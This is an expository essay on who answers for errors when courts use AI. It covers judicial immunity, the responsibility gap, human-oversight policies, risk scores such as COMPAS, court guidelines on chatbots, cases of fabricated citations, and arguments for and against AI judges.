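Judges are disciplined for misconduct, such as taking bribes or abusing litigants, and seldom for being wrong. Under US federal law, a chief judge can dismiss a complaint that directly concerns the merits of a ruling. Only Congress can remove a federal judge, and it has removed eight in more than two centuries. These limits are meant to protect judges' independence, since a judge who could lose her job over an unpopular ruling would be tempted to please whoever could remove her.

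Judges almost never compensate the people they harm, because the law gives them immunity from damages for their judicial acts. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to sterilise her fifteen-year-old daughter, without holding a hearing or appointing a lawyer for the girl. The girl was told that surgeons were removing her appendix, and she learned the truth after she married and could not conceive. The US Supreme Court ruled that she could not recover damages from the judge, because approving the request was a judicial act and he had not clearly lacked all jurisdiction. Immunity covers even malicious rulings, though it does not prevent criminal prosecution.

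The public sometimes pays instead. A federal prisoner who proves his innocence can receive up to $50,000 for each year in prison, or $100,000 for each year under a death sentence. Someone who spends a month in jail before prosecutors drop the charges usually gets nothing.

AI could in principle improve this because software companies do not have a judge's immunity, but suing them is difficult in practice. June Rodgers sued the foundation that developed the Public Safety Assessment after a man whom a New Jersey court had released killed her son. A federal appeals court rejected her claim in 2020, partly because the score was not a "product" under the state's product liability law. The EU's new product liability directive does cover software, starting with products sold after December 9, 2026. But it compensates only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for time in jail or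 most losses from a wrong judgment.

### The responsibility gap

A deeper objection is that AI can cause harms for which nobody is responsible at all. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004):

1. A person can fairly be responsible for an outcome only if she knew enough about what was happening and had enough control to change it.
2. The maker of a conventional machine decides in advance how it will behave. If it fails in normal use, the maker is responsible. If it fails because the operator ignored the instructions, the operator is.
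3. A learning system follows rules derived from data or experience, which its makers did not write.
4. Neither the makers nor the operator can therefore predict or control everything it does.
5. For some of the harm it causes, then, nobody can fairly be responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

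The responsibility gap argument is strongest for machines that act on their own. In court, an AI draft has no legal effect until a judge chooses to sign it. A company cannot predict which case its model will invent, but judges now know that this sometimes happens, and a judge can look up every citation. So there is no responsibility gap when a judge signs an order that relies on a nonexistent case.

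The argument also applies poorly to simple risk scores. The designers of the Public Safety Assessment chose its weights, so they know exactly how it will score any defendant. Neither they nor a judge working alone can predict whether the defendant will reoffend.

The argument is stronger when checking would defeat the purpose of using the system. In a hypothetical case, a model summarises a 400-page file for a judge but omits a witness's statement that he saw the attacker only from behind, and the judge convicts. She could have read all 400 pages, but then she would not have needed the summary. The court had tested the tool on other files and found it reliable, and the company could not have foreseen this particular omission.

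Even here, several people had partial control. The judge chose what to use the summary for, the court decided how much time she had, and the company chose which tests to run. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. A court can reduce this problem by assigning duties in advance, such as requiring judges to read the testimony of every witness who identified the defendant. It could also promise to reopen any case in which a summary omitted important evidence, even if no one was to blame.

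Human error, like AI error, can leave nobody to answer for it. If an honest eyewitness identifies the wrong man and a careful jury believes her, an innocent person goes to prison and perhaps nobody deserves blame. Courts already have such cases, though AI may make them more common.

### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries more that the wrong person will take the blame than that nobody will. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Accounts of the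 crash focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that automation helped cause those mistakes by leaving pilots with little practice at flying manually and then handing them control in an emergency.

The two US federal judges who withdrew rulings in 2025 traced the errors to an intern and a clerk. These cases are a poor example of Elish's pattern, because anyone in either office could have checked the citations. Her claim would apply better to the Los Angeles staff attorneys, who have about four minutes for each default judgment. If the court gave them an AI assistant, cut their time to two minutes and blamed them for each defect the assistant missed, they would be answering for failures that the court had made hard to avoid.

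One reply is that a judge who chooses to use a tool accepts responsibility for its errors. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens defended a similar idea for military robots in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). They argued that a person of sufficiently high rank could become responsible for a robot's actions by agreeing to it beforehand, even without being able to control the robot.

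Having a judge accept responsibility for an AI tool's errors works well when she decides to try a chatbot, but less well when her court puts a risk score in every file, since she didn't choose that tool and may have no way to test it. In that case, whoever bought the tool should accept responsibility. Even when a judge does accept it, she usually cannot be sued and is unlikely to be disciplined, so litigants still bear most of the harm from the tool's errors.

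### Whether human oversight is enough

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight, and that the policies therefore make matters worse. An agency can keep using a flawed tool by telling critics that a person makes the final decision, and that person takes the blame when the tool fails.

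Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price are more hopeful about oversight in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that adding a person to an automated process does not automatically fix it, but they think many such arrangements fail because lawmakers never decide what the person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, slow the process down, treat the people affected with dignity, or take responsibility. Correcting errors requires time, information and the power to overrule the system, while hearing a tenant's side before an eviction has different requirements. They want lawmakers to choose the role and then regulate the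 person and machine together, drawing on what engineers have learned about how people work with machines.

The evidence on AI advice supports both positions. Many doctors followed wrong advice despite training and ample time, while the Los Angeles law students caught most of their assistant's mistakes when it linked to quotations they could check in seconds. Good design can therefore make oversight work for some tasks. But a court that merely assumes its judges will catch errors cannot answer Green's objection, and it can infer little about a different tool from the Los Angeles result. Green's demand for evidence before adoption seems right even if Crootof, Kaminski and Price are right about design.

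### Rules for risk scores

*State v. Loomis* (2016) relies heavily on the judge to oversee the use of COMPAS scores. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and was sentenced to six years in prison. He objected that the formula behind his COMPAS score was secret. The state's Supreme Court held that a judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge may consider it when deciding whether a defendant can be supervised safely in the community, but it cannot be the deciding factor, and the judge must explain which other factors support the sentence.

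Reports containing the score must also include warnings to judges that the weighting of factors is secret, that studies suggest the tool may classify too many minority offenders as high-risk, that no validation study existed for Wisconsin at that time, and that the tool needs to be kept up to date. The court added that COMPAS was designed for decisions by the prison system, not for sentencing.

The ruling strengthens the duty to give reasons but may make reversal less likely. A judge who decides that an offender cannot live safely in the community will often imprison him, so a score can influence the decision to imprison even though it is not supposed to determine it. If she then lists other factors that support the sentence, an appeals court has almost no way to tell how much the score mattered. The warnings also include no method for adjusting for the problems they describe. A judge who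 reads that scores may be too high for some groups still does not know whether the score is too high for the man in front of her, or by how much.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) divides responsibility between the company that provides an AI system and the court that uses it. It classifies as high-risk any system intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It excludes software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments. Under Article 14, the company must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the court to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

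This is closer than Wisconsin's warnings to what Crootof, Kaminski and Price recommend, because it assigns duties to people other than the judge. Article 14 would still not satisfy Green, since it does not require a court to measure whether its judges catch wrong output. It is also unclear how the act applies to a judge who opens an ordinary chatbot. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the use its provider intends, and companies do not sell general chatbots specifically for judging. Someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, but it seems odd to treat a judge who uses a chatbot as a software provider.

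None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind.

### Guidelines for judges who use chatbots

Quebec's courts hold the judge entirely responsible. On August 31, 2026, the province's four chief judges signed Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. Under these guidelines, a judge answers for the reasoning, facts and citations in her decisions and for all consequences of using a generative AI tool, and she cannot attribute any error to the tool.

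The guidelines list legal reasoning, assessing evidence and drafting any part of the reasons as "not recommended" uses of AI. The next paragraph is firmer, stating that AI "must not" be used to determine an outcome, interpret disputed facts or formulate reasons. But the document describes itself as a set of recommendations and names no penalty. The press release that announced it, the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), also describes it as a set of recommendations. In effect, the chief judges have strongly advised their colleagues not to use AI for these tasks but have not made doing so an offence.

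The Canadian Press reports that a Quebec judge may use AI to correct or translate her own writing, but the official text of the guidelines excludes draft judgments. She may also have it build a chronology from facts she has already identified or produce a strictly descriptive summary, if she checks everything against the source. The guidelines distinguish between reporting what someone said, which AI may help with, and selecting what is relevant or credible, which only the judge may do. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice because every summary leaves something out, and choosing what to omit partly involves judging what is relevant.

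The guidelines end with an optional checklist, which includes whether the judge formed her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. Forming her own analysis first protects her from anchoring on the AI's answer, and the record gives an investigator something to examine later. According to the guidelines, checking the AI's work may use up all the time it saved. A judge with a heavy caseload therefore has a reason to check less, and others may not know if she does.

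The Canadian Judicial Council, which covers federally appointed judges, published new guidelines on AI on October 20, 2026. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) reports that they sort uses into permitted, limited and prohibited. Judges may not use AI to decide questions of fact or law or to assess credibility. They may use it, with independent verification, to look for inconsistencies in the evidence or identify a range of possible sentences, although both uses could easily influence the result. Judges generally do not have to disclose their own use of AI. They therefore don't have to explain every spelling correction, but a litigant who doesn't know that AI found an apparent inconsistency in his testimony cannot ask whether it missed an innocent explanation.

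The US federal courts have only interim guidance on AI, issued on July 31, 2025, which the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described in a letter to the Senate. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. Under the guidance, users should verify all output independently and consider whether to disclose AI use, though they are not required to disclose it. People who approve the use of AI are responsible as well as those who use it, so a judge who lets her clerk use a chatbot answers for the result.

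The letter calls these "general, non-technical suggestions". The courts have not published the guidance, according to a Reuters report relayed by InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), so a litigant cannot compare a judge's conduct with the exact wording. In September 2026 Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the courts' AI task force, said further work might appear within the next year.

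### *Campos v. Munoz*

Lawyers who file fictional cases often pay fines. After *Campos v. Munoz* (2026), the California dispute over visits with a dog, the question arose whether judges who sign orders containing such cases should face discipline. The opinion, reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, holds that a court abuses its discretion when it relies in material part on fictional cases. The appeals court did not find that the result was wrong. The same factors might have supported the same order under real law, but the fictional cases might have affected how much weight the trial court gave those factors.

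The people involved faced very different consequences:

| Person | Part in the error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Munoz's lawyer | Cited the fake cases, then insisted on appeal that they were real | $5,000 fine and a report to the State Bar |
| Torres Campos's lawyer | Copied the fake cases into the proposed order | Criticism in the opinion, no fine |
| Court commissioner acting as judge | Signed the order | A finding of legal error, no discipline |
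| Torres Campos | None personally, beyond hiring his lawyer | Lost the appeal |

Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* reports that the commissioner has since become a Superior Court judge. The appeals court sympathized with trial courts that rely on lawyers to draft their orders, but held that judges as well as lawyers must verify the citations.

Eight days later, without changing the judgment, the court added a passage about a California standard in force since September 2025. The standard tells judges who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to check its output, but it seems to apply only when judges or their staff use AI themselves. The court considered it equally important for judges and their staff to check orders that lawyers have drafted, and recommended that the state's judicial authorities consider rules on this.

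Some descriptions of the case go further than the opinion. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports a San Diego judge's view that the case put judges on notice that approving AI-generated work unchecked is grounds for discipline. The opinion does not refer the commissioner for discipline or state that anyone should discipline a judge for this. Barmann (2026), in *Don't sign blind*, more accurately interprets it to mean that judges now share responsibility for making sure the law they rely on is real. A disciplinary body might treat a later failure to check as misconduct, but that would go beyond the opinion.

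Mixon argues in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* that reversal should be automatic when a decision rests on nonexistent cases, because an appeals court cannot properly review such a decision. The court would not ask whether the error affected the result. This rule would have helped Torres Campos, who lost because of something his lawyer did, and it would give judges a strong reason to check citations. But the winning side would have to argue the case again even if it had deserved to win and had nothing to do with the fabrication. A lawyer who expected to lose could also slip a fake case into a proposed order and raise it on appeal. California's rule that a party must object promptly is meant to prevent such tactics. An automatic rule could make an exception for whoever drafted the order, but Torres Campos would then have lost anyway.

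### The New York bill

A bill that State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in November 2026 would explicitly treat "fabricated legal authority" in a judge's order as misconduct, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate how culpable the judge was and whether the fabrication affected the outcome, then decide whether to punish the judge. Judges could still use AI. Hinchey says the law would be the first of its kind in the country.

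The bill has not passed. Hinchey hopes to pass it in the 2027 session, but she will need to reintroduce it because unpassed bills lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends in December 2026.

The main argument against the bill is that discipline for legal errors threatens judicial independence. That concern is weaker for fabricated cases than for almost any other error. A judge can check in a minute whether a case exists, and the answer does not depend on anyone's politics, so disciplining her for not checking does not punish her view of the law. The inquiry into culpability also makes it possible to treat a judge who ignored repeated warnings differently from one whose clerk deceived her.

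A narrow rule also has a drawback, because it covers the errors that are easiest to prove. A judge could face an investigation for citing one invented case in support of a correct ruling. But the rule would not cover a judge who rules against the wrong person because they adopted an AI summary that left out a witness's doubts, since no fabricated authority was cited.

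## Whether making fewer errors settles the question

Judges rarely answer for their mistakes, but many people would still not want an AI system to decide cases instead, even if they accepted that it was more accurate. Some think the risk is too uncertain, and others think a human decision is worth some extra errors.

### Comparing AI with real judges

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that critics of AI in government compare it with an ideal that no official meets. They write about government agencies, but their argument also applies to courts:

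1. Someone or something has to decide each case, and both people and software make mistakes.
2. People forget things, get tired, hold prejudices and go along with their colleagues.
3. An AI system's mistakes are therefore a reason to reject it only if the people who would otherwise decide do better.
4. An agency should use whichever works better for the task.

*Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, a summary from Coglianese's law school, lists three conditions a task must meet before software is a plausible substitute for a person. Officials must be able to state the goal precisely, the task must recur often enough to produce plenty of data, and the data must keep up with changes in the world. Predicting missed court dates can meet all three. Deciding which parent a child should live with fails the first, because people disagree about the goal. Coglianese and Lai would also have an agency test how a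 system affects the people it decides about and the wider public, so they don't think a lower error rate is enough by itself.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this reasoning the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people. They object that a machine decides differently from a person, not just more accurately, because it relies on what can be turned into data, and this can change what the decision is about. The objection has little force where everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, as with a missed court date. It is much stronger for sentencing, where a score can predict reoffending but can't determine what punishment someone deserves.

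Winter (2022) argues in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* that AI has a further advantage because it can show the public the available choices. In one simulation of New York bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues set their algorithm to keep crime at the level judges achieved, and it jailed 40.8% fewer Black defendants and 44.6% fewer Hispanic defendants. In another, it kept the number of people in jail constant and released every racial group at the same rate, and crime fell by 23%. A legislature could choose openly between such options. Judges make similar trade-offs now, but nobody can see what the alternatives would have been.

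### Noise and repeated mistakes

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, gives a reason to expect algorithms to do well in these comparisons. A fixed formula has no noise, meaning that it always gives the same answer for the same facts. If similar cases deserve similar treatment, this consistency is an advantage apart from any reduction in errors. His *Governing by Algorithm* (2022) adds that algorithms do not use mental shortcuts and so can avoid some human biases. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), he connects the bail research to much older findings that statistical prediction often beats expert judgment.

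Winter's main example of bias is that New York judges give too much weight to the current charge. He says they treat high-risk people as low-risk when the charge is minor, and low-risk people as high-risk when it is serious. A judge might do this deliberately, because the same chance of reoffending matters more if the likely crime is worse. But New York law required judges to consider the risk of missing court, which weakens this justification.

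Sunstein concedes that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination reflected in its data. Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) also quotes him conceding that the best 10% of judges do better than a bail algorithm. Replacing every judge would therefore make some defendants worse off, even if decisions improved on average. His point about noise doesn't extend to chatbots, which can answer the same prompt in different ways.

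Removing noise can also concentrate mistakes on the same people. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision does not always wrong the person it affects. An employer who rejects an applicant for a silly reason may do him little harm, since he can apply elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same arbitrary algorithm, it shuts him out everywhere, and an arbitrary reason can't justify excluding him from so much.

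Unlike an employer, a court owes every litigant a decision according to law, so even one decision that departs from the law wrongs the litigant. Repeated errors against the same person make the wrong worse. Suppose 1,000 people each face three decisions, on bail, sentence and parole, and 10% of the decisions, or 300, are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 271 people suffer at least one wrong decision, and about one person suffers three. If the errors all come from a single flawed score, 100 people suffer three wrong decisions each and everyone else suffers none.

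Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness so that the same people do not always lose. An employer could do this, but a court that decided bail partly by lottery would bring back the noise that Sunstein wants to remove. Using different tools at different stages would be easier to defend, as long as they were not all trained on the same flawed records.

### Judging an AI judge by its opinions

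Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, goes further than Coglianese and Lai and argues that an AI system could in principle replace judges altogether. He proposes a test named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges would write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts would compare them without knowing who wrote which. His argument runs:

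1. We want judges because we want sound decisions, and how they reach them matters only as a means to that end.
2. If experts find an opinion persuasive, they have concluded that its result is correct.
3. If a program's opinions persuade the experts at least as often as the average judge's, its decisions are at least as sound.
4. We should then accept the program as a judge, provided that it is secure against hacking.

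The program only has to match the people it would replace. For a traffic court that means the average traffic judge, and for the US Supreme Court it means the experienced appeals judges whom presidents usually nominate.

The weakest step is the inference that a persuasive opinion is correct. An opinion that leaves out important evidence can still persuade experts who don't have the case file, which is also a problem with the ratings of Pakistani judges' opinions. Volokh limits the test to questions of law and its application, and says that findings of fact need a different test. But leaving out important evidence would distort a legal argument too. The test also rewards persuasive writing, which may improve faster than a model's accuracy.

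In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi objects to evaluating AI systems by their output at all. He argues that even if a system could predict exactly how a good judge would decide, it would do so from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, which are not the kind of reasons a valid judicial decision needs.

Volokh anticipates this kind of objection by imagining two AI judges. Judge Hal works through the rules of law, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and compares them with precedent. Volokh thinks we should prefer Robby if experts find that its opinions follow the law more closely. He also points out that human judges often don't know why they believed a witness and come up with explanations afterwards. This is a good reply where others can check the decision against settled law. It is less convincing where a case could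 reasonably go either way, because the losing party has little to assess except the reasons, and Robby's reasons have no connection to how it chose the result.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, complain that people demand more openness from algorithms than from human officials. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, puts their argument into premises:

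1. AI decision-makers whose workings nobody can follow are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore the concern is mistaken.

Zerilli and colleagues support the comparison with evidence that people often misunderstand their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. They want a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but think these explanations should resemble the ones officials give, which are usually a few sentences about what mattered most. A list of a model's internal weights would be longer but no more useful.

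Hill accepts that AI can be as transparent as people, but denies that this is enough. Human thinking is also hidden, he argues, but it works in similar ways in everyone, and we know from long experience what it tends to produce. AI systems differ from each other, change quickly and may go wrong in new ways, so there is more reason to examine how they work. Some of his examples concern AI that destroys humanity, but he makes the same point about discrimination. We know roughly how prejudiced officials behave, while an AI system might disadvantage people through a combination of facts that nobody thought to check.

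Hill overstates how uniform people are, since asylum judges in the same court can differ enormously in their decisions. But he is right that unfamiliar errors can justify extra scrutiny. Judges had little reason to check whether cited cases existed until language models began generating fake ones.

People do seem to apply different standards. In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022), reporting on the research for the British Psychological Society, explains that people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. That mistake may be why the double standard exists, but Hill could still be right that there are better reasons for it.

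The double standard argument is about transparency. Someone could accept it completely and still reject an AI system because it makes too many mistakes.

### Known and unknown risks

Even someone who wants to minimise errors has to decide what to do when nobody knows a system's error rate. The precautionary argument favours keeping judges for now:

1. Judges' mistakes are serious, but courts are familiar with them and have procedures to limit them.
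2. Nobody knows how often a new system will err in real cases, or what kinds of error it will make.
3. Some of those errors will cause harm that nobody can undo.
4. An institution should not risk making such harm more common without good evidence that the change is worthwhile.
5. Courts should therefore keep human judges until they have that evidence.

A hypothetical court decides 10,000 cases a year, and its judges err in 5% of them, or 500 cases. A new system would err in either 2% or 6% of cases, with both rates equally likely. It would make 400 errors a year on average, but 600 in the worst case.

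A court that wants the fewest errors on average should use the system if the chance that its error rate is 2% exceeds one in four. If the court considers only the worst case, it should keep its judges even if that chance is 99%, which seems far too cautious. Keeping the judges also has a worst case, in which the system would have made only 200 errors and 300 people a year suffer wrong decisions without knowing that the court could have spared them.

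The court can also run a trial. Suppose it gives the system 1,000 randomly chosen cases in the first year, finds out which error rate is right, and uses whichever does better from then on. The table compares this with the alternatives over five years:

| Policy | Errors if the system's rate is 2% | Errors if it is 6% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the judges | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Use the system and never check it | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
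| Try the system on 1,000 cases, then choose | 1,270 | 2,510 | 1,890 |
| Use the system in every case, check after a year, then choose | 1,000 | 2,600 | 1,800 |

The trial satisfies almost everyone. Compared with keeping the judges, it prevents 610 errors on average and adds only ten in the worst case. Using the system everywhere for a year does slightly better on average, but adds 100 errors if the system is worse than the judges. It also depends on the court being able to go back to its judges, which would be hard if it had already let many of them go.

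The law could also become harder to change, as Crootof (2019) warns in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*. A system that learns from past rulings may keep repeating them after human judges would have started ruling differently.

The example also assumes that the court can recognise errors. The system should make about 20 errors in the trial if its rate is 2% and about 60 if it is 6%, so random variation is unlikely to make one rate look like the other. But if auditors found 20 errors, the system might have made only those 20, or it might have made 60, of which the auditors missed 40. Auditing a random sample of the judges' cases in the same way would help, unless the system's errors were harder to notice than the judges'. Real courts also rarely know their judges' error rate.

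### Starting with minor cases

In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, the journalist David Lat proposes that courts begin by trying AI judges in minor cases if all parties agree, perhaps with a right of appeal to a human judge. He was about to contest a months-old traffic ticket, and says he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot".

Lat's proposal limits the harm from a bad system and places the risk on people who accept it. Volokh similarly calls arbitration a "test bench" for AI judges. In arbitration, parties agree to have someone other than a court decide their dispute. Feiner, in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, reports that Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs an arbitration organisation, is already working on an AI decision-maker. Despite the article's title, her project is unrelated to the chatbot that researchers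 tested in Pakistan.

Traffic tickets involve short files and simple rules, so a good result in a trial limited to them would be weak evidence of how an AI judge would handle custody or assault cases. People who volunteer for the trial may also have unusually simple cases. A court could address this by asking for consent first and then randomly choosing which volunteers get the AI judge.

Consent may also mean less than it appears to. Most people sued over debts in Los Angeles never respond, so they can't consent. Someone in jail might accept an AI hearing because it would come sooner, just as innocent people sometimes plead guilty to get out. A robbery victim has no say in whether an AI system releases the robber.

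### Is caution a preference for the familiar?

Winter suspects that some resistance to AI judges comes from a general tendency to prefer the status quo. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this tendency. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether decreasing it would be good. If she says no, she has to explain why the present amount is best. If she can't, she may prefer it only because it is the status quo.

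For example, a critic might object that AI advice would make judges' sentences more uniform. If she would also object to making them less uniform, she needs a reason to keep their disagreement at about its current level. The disruption of changing the system could be one, and Bostrom and Ord allow for such reasons.

We can also test our preference for judges by reversing the choice. If courts had always used AI and we would refuse to replace it with judges who err in 5% of cases, our preference for judges today may come from familiarity. But the comparison is fair only if the AI's error rate is equally uncertain in both situations. A court that had used the system for decades would probably know whether the rate was 2% or 6%, which would be a good reason to treat the two situations differently. The precautionary argument therefore justifies waiting for evidence about a new system, but not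 refusing every trial that could supply it.

In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) count it as a mild form of algorithm aversion when people prefer a human decision-maker to an algorithm without clear evidence about which performs better. However, *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a person and an algorithm in various settings split about equally. Many switched to the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not.

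### The value of the process

Some critics would object even to a system with a proven record. The philosopher John Tasioulas argues in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023) that debates about AI judges concentrate too much on outputs:

1. The rule of law requires correct decisions, but also a certain kind of process. The judge should be able to explain her decision and answer for it, and she and the litigant should stand in a reciprocal relationship as people who live under the same law.
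2. An AI system cannot take part in such a process as a human judge can.
3. Replacing a judge with AI therefore loses something valuable, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes.

Tasioulas thinks the loss is a reason not to replace a judge with AI, but that the other considerations may outweigh it.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, describe the American legal theorist Lon Fuller's view that adjudication is distinctive because it lets people influence the result with evidence and reasoned argument. On this view, a machine that can't respond to reasons can't provide a real hearing.

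Volokh would reply that an oath or a sense of responsibility matters only because it leads to better decisions. Human judges also often fall short in explaining and answering for their decisions. But a judge who explains herself badly can still be asked to do better, and she can recognise that she has wronged someone.

How much process defendants would lose if AI replaced human decision-makers depends on how much they get now. A defendant facing prison usually gets a hearing, a lawyer and a judge who must listen. But a Los Angeles defendant who never answers a debt claim gets only about four minutes of a staff attorney's time, so replacing the attorney with AI would take away very little process.

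### Mercy and departures from the rules

Posner and Saran raise the possibility that the judges who did worse than GPT-5 on a legal question with a settled answer may have departed from the rule because following it would be unjust. The argument is that legislators write general rules, that any general rule will produce unjust results in some cases, and that a good judge will notice those cases. A system that follows every rule strictly would make fewer legal errors but more unjust decisions.

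Judges who are free to show mercy can also use that freedom unfairly. In Virginia, judges' departures from a risk tool tended to favour young defendants but disadvantage Black ones. Leniency should not depend on race, but removing all discretion would also remove the leniency that a young offender may deserve.

Volokh thinks AI could make merciful decisions without feeling mercy. If the experts in his test value compassion, they can reward it, and the winning program will produce judgments they consider compassionate. Training a program this way is difficult. GPT-4o dismissed sympathetic facts even when Posner and Saran told it to consider them. Other models may follow such instructions too readily and favor whichever party tells the saddest story.

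The same disagreement arises over changes in the law. Winter quotes Crootof's view that human judges are "uniquely able to oversee legal evolution" because they are sensitive to changing social norms. He replies that a judge learns about those norms from her acquaintances and the news she follows, while AI can learn from much more. That may make AI better at detecting what most people think. But courts sometimes have to protect people the majority dislikes, and a good summary of public opinion would not help them do that.

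### Biased judges and biased systems

Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, rejects the claim that biased judges and biased AI are equally bad. She relies on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, who found that people accept a decision more readily, even when they lose, if they think the procedure was fair. Her argument is roughly this:

1. People judge a procedure by whether they could present their side, whether the authority seemed to be trying to be fair, whether it treated them with respect, and whether it was neutral.
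2. AI can damage these perceptions in ways that human judges do not.
3. The fact that judges are also biased is therefore not enough to justify replacing them with AI.

Bias in an AI system may come from associations that nobody knows it has made, and it can spread much further than one judge's prejudice. A litigant who thinks a judge is prejudiced can point to a remark she made or ask for another judge. If he suspects the software, he may not know what to complain about, and every other court may use the same software.

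Supporters of algorithms can reply that an investigator with access to a system can test it for bias far more easily than she can test a judge. That is true, but such testing mainly helps groups, and only after someone has collected the data, so it does little for a litigant at his own hearing. The more serious weakness in Lopes's argument is that it concerns perceptions, and a charming judge can make a biased procedure feel fair.

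Without relying on perceptions, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that an algorithm left to itself cannot treat similar cases alike in a society with deep injustices, because its model of which cases are similar is too crude. A score that counts arrests, for example, treats a man from a heavily policed neighbourhood like anyone else with the same record. A judge might see the difference, although many judges also just count the arrests.

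### Judicial independence

Winter thinks that AI could treat people more equally than judges do, and that it would only need to be better than people, not perfect. He still sees a danger that would remain even if AI made no mistakes:

1. Human judges have a democratic legitimacy that an AI system would lack.
2. Legislators would therefore feel freer to give an AI judge detailed instructions and little discretion. Voters who disliked its rulings would blame the legislators and press them to do so.
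3. Power would move from the courts to the legislature.
4. Independent courts help protect minorities from the majority, and authoritarian governments prefer weak courts.
5. Replacing judges with AI could therefore leave people less protected, even if each decision followed the law more accurately.

Winter calls this outcome uncertain. He also sees a possible benefit, because people might pay less attention to unusual cases and more to what the laws do overall. He disagrees with Andrew Michaels, who fears that without human judges the community of lawyers and law professors would shrink and nobody would notice abuses of power.

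The argument applies to AI that takes over most of a judiciary, but it is weak against an AI judge for traffic tickets or a tool that checks debt files. It matters most in cases against the government. If the state could choose the model, write its instructions and replace it after an unwelcome ruling, citizens could not rely on it to rule against the state, however accurate it was in private disputes.

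### A right to a human decision?

If human decisions have special value, people might have a right to them. European data protection law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, looks for a general justification for such a right and does not find one. He considers four:

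- people might decide more accurately
- individuals have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons
- a machine's decisions might not be reasoned or individual enough
- automated decisions might harm people other than those they concern.

Huq concludes that none of these arguments supports a right to a human decision in every context. Machines are sometimes more accurate, and human institutions often decide without giving reasons or letting people take part. He thinks people would usually be better served by a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

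This fits risk scores better than legal rulings, because no later event shows whether a judge interpreted a contract correctly. Even a well-calibrated score can have different error rates for different groups. Still, Huq's criticism means that supporters of human judges have to say which decisions they mean. Tasioulas and Winter both give reasons that are strong in some cases and weak in others, so their reasons support a rule about particular kinds of case better than a universal right.

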